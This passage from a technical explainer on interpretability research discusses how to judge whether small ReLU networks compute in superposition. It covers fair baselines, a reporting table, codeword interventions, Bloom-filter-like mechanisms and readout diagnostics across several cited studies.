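Training tunes a network's weights over thousands of optimization steps. If the baseline keeps the constants its author first wrote down, part of the gap reflects this difference in tuning.

In the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, the size of the gap depends on the decoder. Storing two yes/no features in one dimension had a total error of 2p², compared with p for dropping one of them. At p = 0.4, superposition's error is lower by 0.08, but by only 0.018 when both solutions use the best possible decoder. Shi and colleagues define the benefit of superposition as the gap after this optimization, and distinguish it from the difference between two particular decoding procedures.

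Unequal tuning can also favor the reference. In their first comparison, Borobia and colleagues fixed the network's threshold at ½ and compared it with the best of 18 probe configurations. Many of the probes had tuned thresholds, and many read the neurons' inputs before the ReLU, which the network's output layer does not receive. A fairer version restricted the probe to the neurons' outputs and used validation data to choose one threshold for each side. Even then, a bug in the threshold selection lowered the network's result by up to five active features at the largest width and reversed the sign of one result until they fixed it.

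They also checked the comparison itself by running it on untrained networks. The probe beat the network's own readout there by 1 to 2.6 active features, so the procedure doesn't automatically favor the readout. A loss comparison can be checked in the same way, by running the full evaluation on a solution whose status is already clear, such as pair-sharing, and seeing whether it receives credit for superposition.

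For the ReLU task, training the baseline is a simple way to equalize the effort between it and the main network. The baseline allows each feature to connect to only one neuron in W_in, leaves W_out free, and uses the same loss, number of steps and number of seeds as the main network. Training can find offsets and unequal output weights that a formula would miss. Researchers should choose the grouping of features and any other settings on validation data, and use the test set only once.

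### A reporting table to copy

The table below covers the running example and reports losses per active feature. The baselines are the values calculated in earlier sections, and "unknown" marks a result that a new experiment should supply.

| Item | Compressed-computation model | L4-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Features and neurons | 100 features, 50 ReLU neurons | 100 features, 50 ReLU neurons |
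| Other resources | Fixed embedding and skip connection, no biases | None |
| Active feature values | Uniform on [−1, 1] | Uniform on [−1, 1] |
| Feature probability in training | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Labels that the neurons face | ReLU(x) + Mx, with typical entries of M about 0.03 | ReLU(x) |
| Loss | Squared error | Fourth power |
| Trained network | About 0.06 | 0.0018 |
| Output zero | 0.200 | 0.100 |
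| 50 dedicated neurons | 0.108 (0.083 on clean labels) | 0.050 |
| Strongest reference solution | 0.065, ideal fit to I + M with non-negative input weights | 0.0128, pair-sharing |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.057 | Unknown |
| Gap to the strongest reference | 0.005, within rounding | Factor of 7.2, or 98 against 87 neuron equivalents |
| Result under another loss | Unknown | Squared error of about 0.115, 38% above dedicated neurons |
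| Squared error when a feature is positive, negative, inactive | Unknown | About 0.014, 0.002, 0.0022 |
| CV of errors on positive features | Unknown | 0.031 |
| Other test sparsities | Worse on dense inputs | Unknown |
| Training runs | Single-run curves | 10 seeds for per-feature errors, no spread for loss ratios |
| Tuning of the strongest reference | Calculated optimum, no search | Equal output weights of ½, no search |

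## What to show after the baselines are beaten

A network can beat every reference solution in a report and still not compute in superposition, because the comparison rules out only the solutions someone thought of. The compressed-computation model beat the 50-neuron baseline by fitting the mixing in its labels, and its first evaluation had no reference solution that did the same. Shi and colleagues want a check of the mechanism alongside any comparison of losses. For that check, they point to three kinds of evidence that a total loss does not show: the error on each feature, interventions on the network, and an explicit account of its learned weights.

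### A task with an unexpected solution

Suppose a network receives one of eight first names and one of eight last names, and must output "famous" if they belong to the same person. Eight of the 64 possible pairs do. A dedicated solution uses eight neurons, one per person, each computing ReLU(first + last − 1).

Researchers studying this task in 2026 first built a superposed solution by hand, with six neurons. Each neuron reads the first and last names of a group of four people and has a bias of −1, so it fires only when both names come from its group. Each person belongs to three groups, and no two people belong to the same three. A valid pair activates three neurons and a mismatched pair at most two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. These neurons share work in the sense used here, because summing the outputs of one person's three neurons and subtracting 2.5 gives a positive result only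 for that person. Six neurons therefore support eight different ANDs.

When the researchers trained a six-neuron network on the task, only a couple of its neurons worked this way. The others formed pairs that use subtraction. Each person has a different number, which is added for their first name and subtracted for their last name. The difference d is zero only when both names belong to the same person. One neuron computes ReLU(d), the other computes ReLU(−d), and activity in either counts against "famous". Two such neurons can check any number of people, as long as no two people share a first or last name.

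For 1,000 people, the subtraction method uses 2 neurons, while the dedicated solution uses 1,000. The two neurons only compute |d|, and both output zero for every valid pair, so no readout can recover which person it was. Someone who counted one AND per person would therefore wrongly credit the method with 500 functions per neuron. The researchers had not anticipated this solution, so a list of baselines written before training would have left it out.

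### How to credit a mixed solution

If a network combines both methods, only the part of the task that depends on its shared neurons should count as computed in superposition. One way to find that part is to silence a group of neurons, refit the output threshold, and count the errors. In the ideal version of the name task, a subtracting pair classifies all 64 pairs correctly by itself. Two neurons from the hand-built superposed solution would accept some mismatched pairs, 24 of the 56 if their groups split the eight people into halves. The accuracy of a network containing both would therefore not be evidence of superposition, even though some of its neurons belong to a superposed scheme. The shared neurons would matter if a later layer needed the person's identity.

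Silencing a group can understate its role when another group performs the same computation. A report should therefore give the errors with each group silenced and with each group acting alone.

The same approach works for the 100 ReLUs. If 30 neurons each served one feature and the other 20 shared the remaining 70 features, the claim of superposition and its baselines should cover only those 70 features and 20 neurons.

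### Codewords in the L4-trained network

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked the mechanism of their L4-trained network in three ways. First, they counted connections, as described earlier, and found short codewords of 5 to 7 neurons.

They then tested whether the codewords determine the output. They activated feature i and copied the resulting values of its codeword neurons onto the codeword neurons of feature j. If the readout identifies features by which neurons are active, feature j should have the largest output. This happened for every pair of features with codewords of equal length, and for 99.9% of pairs in the version with the random embedding.

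The third check compared the readout matrix with a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix. Their cosine similarity, with each matrix treated as one long vector, was 0.996.

These results are easier to interpret when compared with what simpler solutions would give. The values below for the simple solutions follow from their weights, and the swap result for the linear map is a rough estimate.

| Check | L4-trained network | 50 dedicated neurons | Pair-sharing | Linear map of rank 25 |
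|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per codeword | 5 to 7 | 1 for half of the features, 0 for the rest | 1 | 25 |
| Codewords per neuron | 10 to 12 | 1 | 2 | About 50 |
| Swap test | Succeeds for every tested pair | Succeeds for every pair of served features | Ties with the partner feature | Succeeds for most pairs |
| Cosine with scaled pseudoinverse | 0.996 | 1 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Own output when the feature is 1 | 0.81 | 1 or 0 | 0.5 | About 0.46 |
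| Own output when the feature is −1 | About 0 | 0 | 0 | About −0.46 |

The codeword counts separate all four solutions, and the response to a negative feature separates the linear map from the rest. The cosine does not distinguish superposition from anything else in the table. The swap test rules out pair-sharing, but a dedicated solution passes it if the test skips features without a codeword. The swap test also provides evidence that the codewords have an effect, since large input weights would matter little if the readout did not use them. It also rules out schemes like the subtraction method, in which the size of a neuron's value carries the information.

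Borobia and colleagues trained similar networks and report a relative distance of 0.726 between the readout of the L4-trained ones and the pseudoinverse. The apparent conflict with a cosine of 0.996 is probably due to scale, which the cosine ignores. With twice as many features as neurons, an unscaled pseudoinverse returns only about half of an active feature's value. The network has to multiply the pseudoinverse by roughly 1.7 to reach a slope of 0.81, and that factor alone produces a distance of about 0.7. For networks trained with squared error, the distance was 0.011, as expected if a dedicated solution's readout exactly inverts its input weights.

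Silencing single neurons would be a useful further test of the codeword account. If that account is right, silencing one neuron should lower the outputs of its 10 to 12 features by about a fifth each, from 0.81 to roughly 0.66. In a dedicated network, silencing a neuron would eliminate one output and leave the others unchanged.

Parts of the mechanism remain unexplained. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the trained readout with a scaled pseudoinverse, the loss rose by 15%. A network trained from the start with a pseudoinverse readout was 5% worse than the original, so most of the 15% arose because the input weights had adapted to the trained readout. The input weights also vary within codewords. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of this variation. But when the researchers fitted weights to a designed code in which every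 neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, the weights varied almost as much.

Shi and colleagues accept that the interventions support the codeword mechanism in this network. They add that the mechanism resembles the sparse codes of Hänni and colleagues, but that this resemblance does not give it the accuracy guarantee of those constructions, which compute Boolean functions.

For the AND task, Newgas used a chart that can show the mechanism even when the weights do not fall into distinct groups. It plots each neuron as a point, with its weights from two chosen input bits as coordinates, and colors the point by how strongly the readout for their AND uses that neuron. The dense circuit described earlier appears as four corners, one for each class of neurons. A dedicated solution would have one strongly colored point, while a linear solution would have colors that change steadily with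 the sum of the two weights. With 100 neurons and 50 active bits, the corner for two negative weights was empty and the weights were spread more evenly, so training had found a different circuit.

### Predicting a network's mistakes

An explanation of a mechanism is more convincing if it predicts when the network will fail. The best example is Gibson's token network in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe it as similar to their own network, but theirs has to reproduce the size of each positive input, while Gibson's only has to identify which inputs are active.

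Gibson's proposed mechanism is a cap. Each token switches on its own set of positions, and a position gets a larger value if several active tokens use it. The skip connection carries this value v forward, and a neuron subtracts whatever exceeds a limit b:

v − ReLU(v − b) = min(v, b)

After this step, a position used by three tokens looks the same as one used by a single token. The readout can then check whether all of a token's positions are on.

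The trained weights fit this account. Wherever an input weight is large and positive, the corresponding output weight is negative, as subtraction requires, and the two patterns match exactly. The account also explains the false positives described earlier and fits the results for near misses, which are inactive tokens with all but one of their positions switched on. These tokens received small, similar probabilities.

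Other solutions would fail differently. If each neuron served one token, the same tokens would fail on every input. If tokens had random directions and a purely linear readout, errors would grow gradually with overlap rather than in distinct steps.

Gibson's explanation is incomplete too. The weights predict larger differences among the correct tokens' scores than the network produces, so the explanation covers which tokens get the highest scores but not why their probabilities are nearly equal. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, almost the same things remain unexplained in both networks: why the weights within codewords are uneven, why the readout differs from a scaled pseudoinverse, and why the trained network outperforms designed ones.

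### What the readout diagnostic measures

Borobia and colleagues tested the two kinds of clean-label network without extracting codewords. They compared each network with a linear readout that bypasses the ReLUs, using the recognition test described earlier, which sets a few features to 1 and applies a threshold to each output.

| Networks trained at p = 0.01 | Squared error | L4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the network and a linear readout agree | 99.1% | 21.8% |
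| Neuron inputs that the ReLUs set to zero | 4.6% | 48.6% |
| Range of leverage across features | 0.009 to 0.994 | 0.480 to 0.519 |

At p = 0.02, agreement was 99.7% and 22.3%. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the networks trained with squared error maintain a linear interface, and that the diagnostic reproduces the distinction earlier work found by other means.

The word "linear" is misleading here because the test inputs are never negative, and a dedicated ReLU neuron is exactly linear on such inputs. A network that computed 50 ReLUs perfectly, each with a dedicated neuron, would agree with the linear readout on every test input. Repeating the test with some features set to −1 would distinguish a dedicated network from a linear one.

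Other results from the same experiment do identify the dedicated solution. The networks trained with squared error recognized a single active feature 49.1% of the time, as expected if half of the features had a neuron. Leverage also points to this solution. In a perfect dedicated solution, it is 1 for features with a neuron and 0 for the rest, and the extremes in the table are close to these values. The L4-trained networks have nearly equal leverage for all features, which rules out a dedicated solution but not pair-sharing, where every feature has a leverage of exactly 0.5.

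The low agreement for L4-trained networks is also weak evidence that their ReLUs help on these inputs. Borobia and colleagues predicted that the network would identify the active features over a wider range than the best linear readout of the same neurons. With four active features, the linear readout was right in 98.5% of trials and the network in 84.4%. The network did better with five (74.5% against 29.4%) and six (42.6% against 13.6%), but neither was reliable there. Even a linear readout of a random code identified three active features in 69.8% of trials.

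A linear readout can recognize features that are all 0 or 1 well, because this is mainly a storage task. The diagnostic can show that a network gives all its features similar room. Showing that the neurons compute ReLUs also requires negative inputs.

### When a network loses to a baseline

The L4-trained network has lower L4 loss than dedicated neurons but higher squared error, with the same weights and codewords in both comparisons. A network can therefore share neurons among functions even when its average loss is higher than a baseline's.

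The same is true of the hand-built AND network and of Newgas's widest dense circuits, which share neurons but have higher error than a simpler solution.

Losing to a baseline is evidence against the narrower claim that sharing neurons lowers this particular loss on these inputs. Showing that a network doesn't compute in superposition requires evidence beyond its loss, about either its neurons or how accurately it computes its functions. For the clean-label network trained with squared error, that evidence is the 50 features it ignores.

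Accuracy can be tested without choosing an average loss. Set one feature to 1 and measure how far its own output is from the correct value:

| Solution | Largest error across features |
|---|---|
| L4-trained network | About 0.19 |
| Best affine function, x/2 + ¼ | 0.25 |
| Compressed-computation model | About 0.4 |
| Pair-sharing | 0.5 |
| 50 dedicated neurons | 1 |

The figures for the two trained networks come from their average responses, which vary little between features. By this measure, the L4-trained network is more accurate than any affine function can be over the whole range from −1 to 1. A full worst-case test would also need to include its largest cross-talk and inputs with several active features.

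The compressed-computation model is harder to classify. It uses several neurons for each feature, so its failure on clean labels does not show that its neurons work separately. Fitting the mixing matrix M also requires shared neurons, so low loss on mixed labels does not show that the neurons compute ReLUs together. A more direct test would set one feature to 1 and compare the neurons' output at the other 99 positions with that feature's column of M. A close match would mean that much of the apparent cross-talk corrects leaks from the skip connection.
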